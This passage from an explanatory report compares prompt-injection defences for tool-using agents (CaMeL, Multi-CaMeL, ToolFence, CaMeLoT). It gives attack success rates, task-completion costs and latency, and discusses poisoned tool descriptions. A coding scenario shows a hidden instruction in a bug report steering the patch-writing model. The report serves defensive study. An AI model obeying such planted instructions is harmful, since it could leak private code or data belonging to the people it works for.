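The table below shows the benefits and drawbacks of these defences. The first two rows are averages across five models, with attacks and ordinary work measured on different benchmarks. The other rows compare CaMeL with *ToolFence* on Qwen3-max.

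| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in each agent | 12.9% → 0.2% | Down 21.6 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 12.9% → 0.0% | Down 24.8 points |
| CaMeL, standard injection tests | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 43.1% |
| *ToolFence*, same tests | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| CaMeL, attacks spread over long tasks | 76.3% → 35.2% | 62.4% → 40.1% |
| *ToolFence*, same tasks | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

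Giving each agent CaMeL lowered scores less with stronger models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Those models also had less to gain from a defence, since attacks on undefended agents succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, in 949 attempts each. The researchers warn that this doesn't show the models are immune, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt, and attackers who adjust their approach have beaten every frontier model in a large test.

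CaMeL was also slow in *ToolFence*'s tests, taking 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 10.3 for *ToolFence* and 6.3 without a defence. *ToolFence*'s researchers had an interest in the outcome, and the tests used Qwen3-max, which is well behind today's best models.

Neither CaMeL nor *ToolFence* fully stops poisoned tool descriptions. On Qwen3-max, these attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time without a defence, 12.3% with CaMeL and 6.1% with *ToolFence*. CaMeL is probably vulnerable because its privileged model has to rely on the descriptions to write a plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed successor, criticises CaMeL's policies as "temporally local" and adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. Such a rule might forbid sending any email after the agent has opened a payroll file.

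CaMeL is poorly suited to coding because its privileged model has to plan before anyone has seen why the test fails. It could write a general plan to run the tests, have the quarantined model produce a patch from the results and the issue, and open a pull request. A hidden instruction then couldn't add a step that posts private code elsewhere. But the model that writes the patch has read the attacker's suggestion. CaMeL would label the patch as derived from untrusted text, but blocking all such patches would also block every fix based on a stranger's bug report. The team therefore has to let the patch through, though it could show the label to the reviewer.
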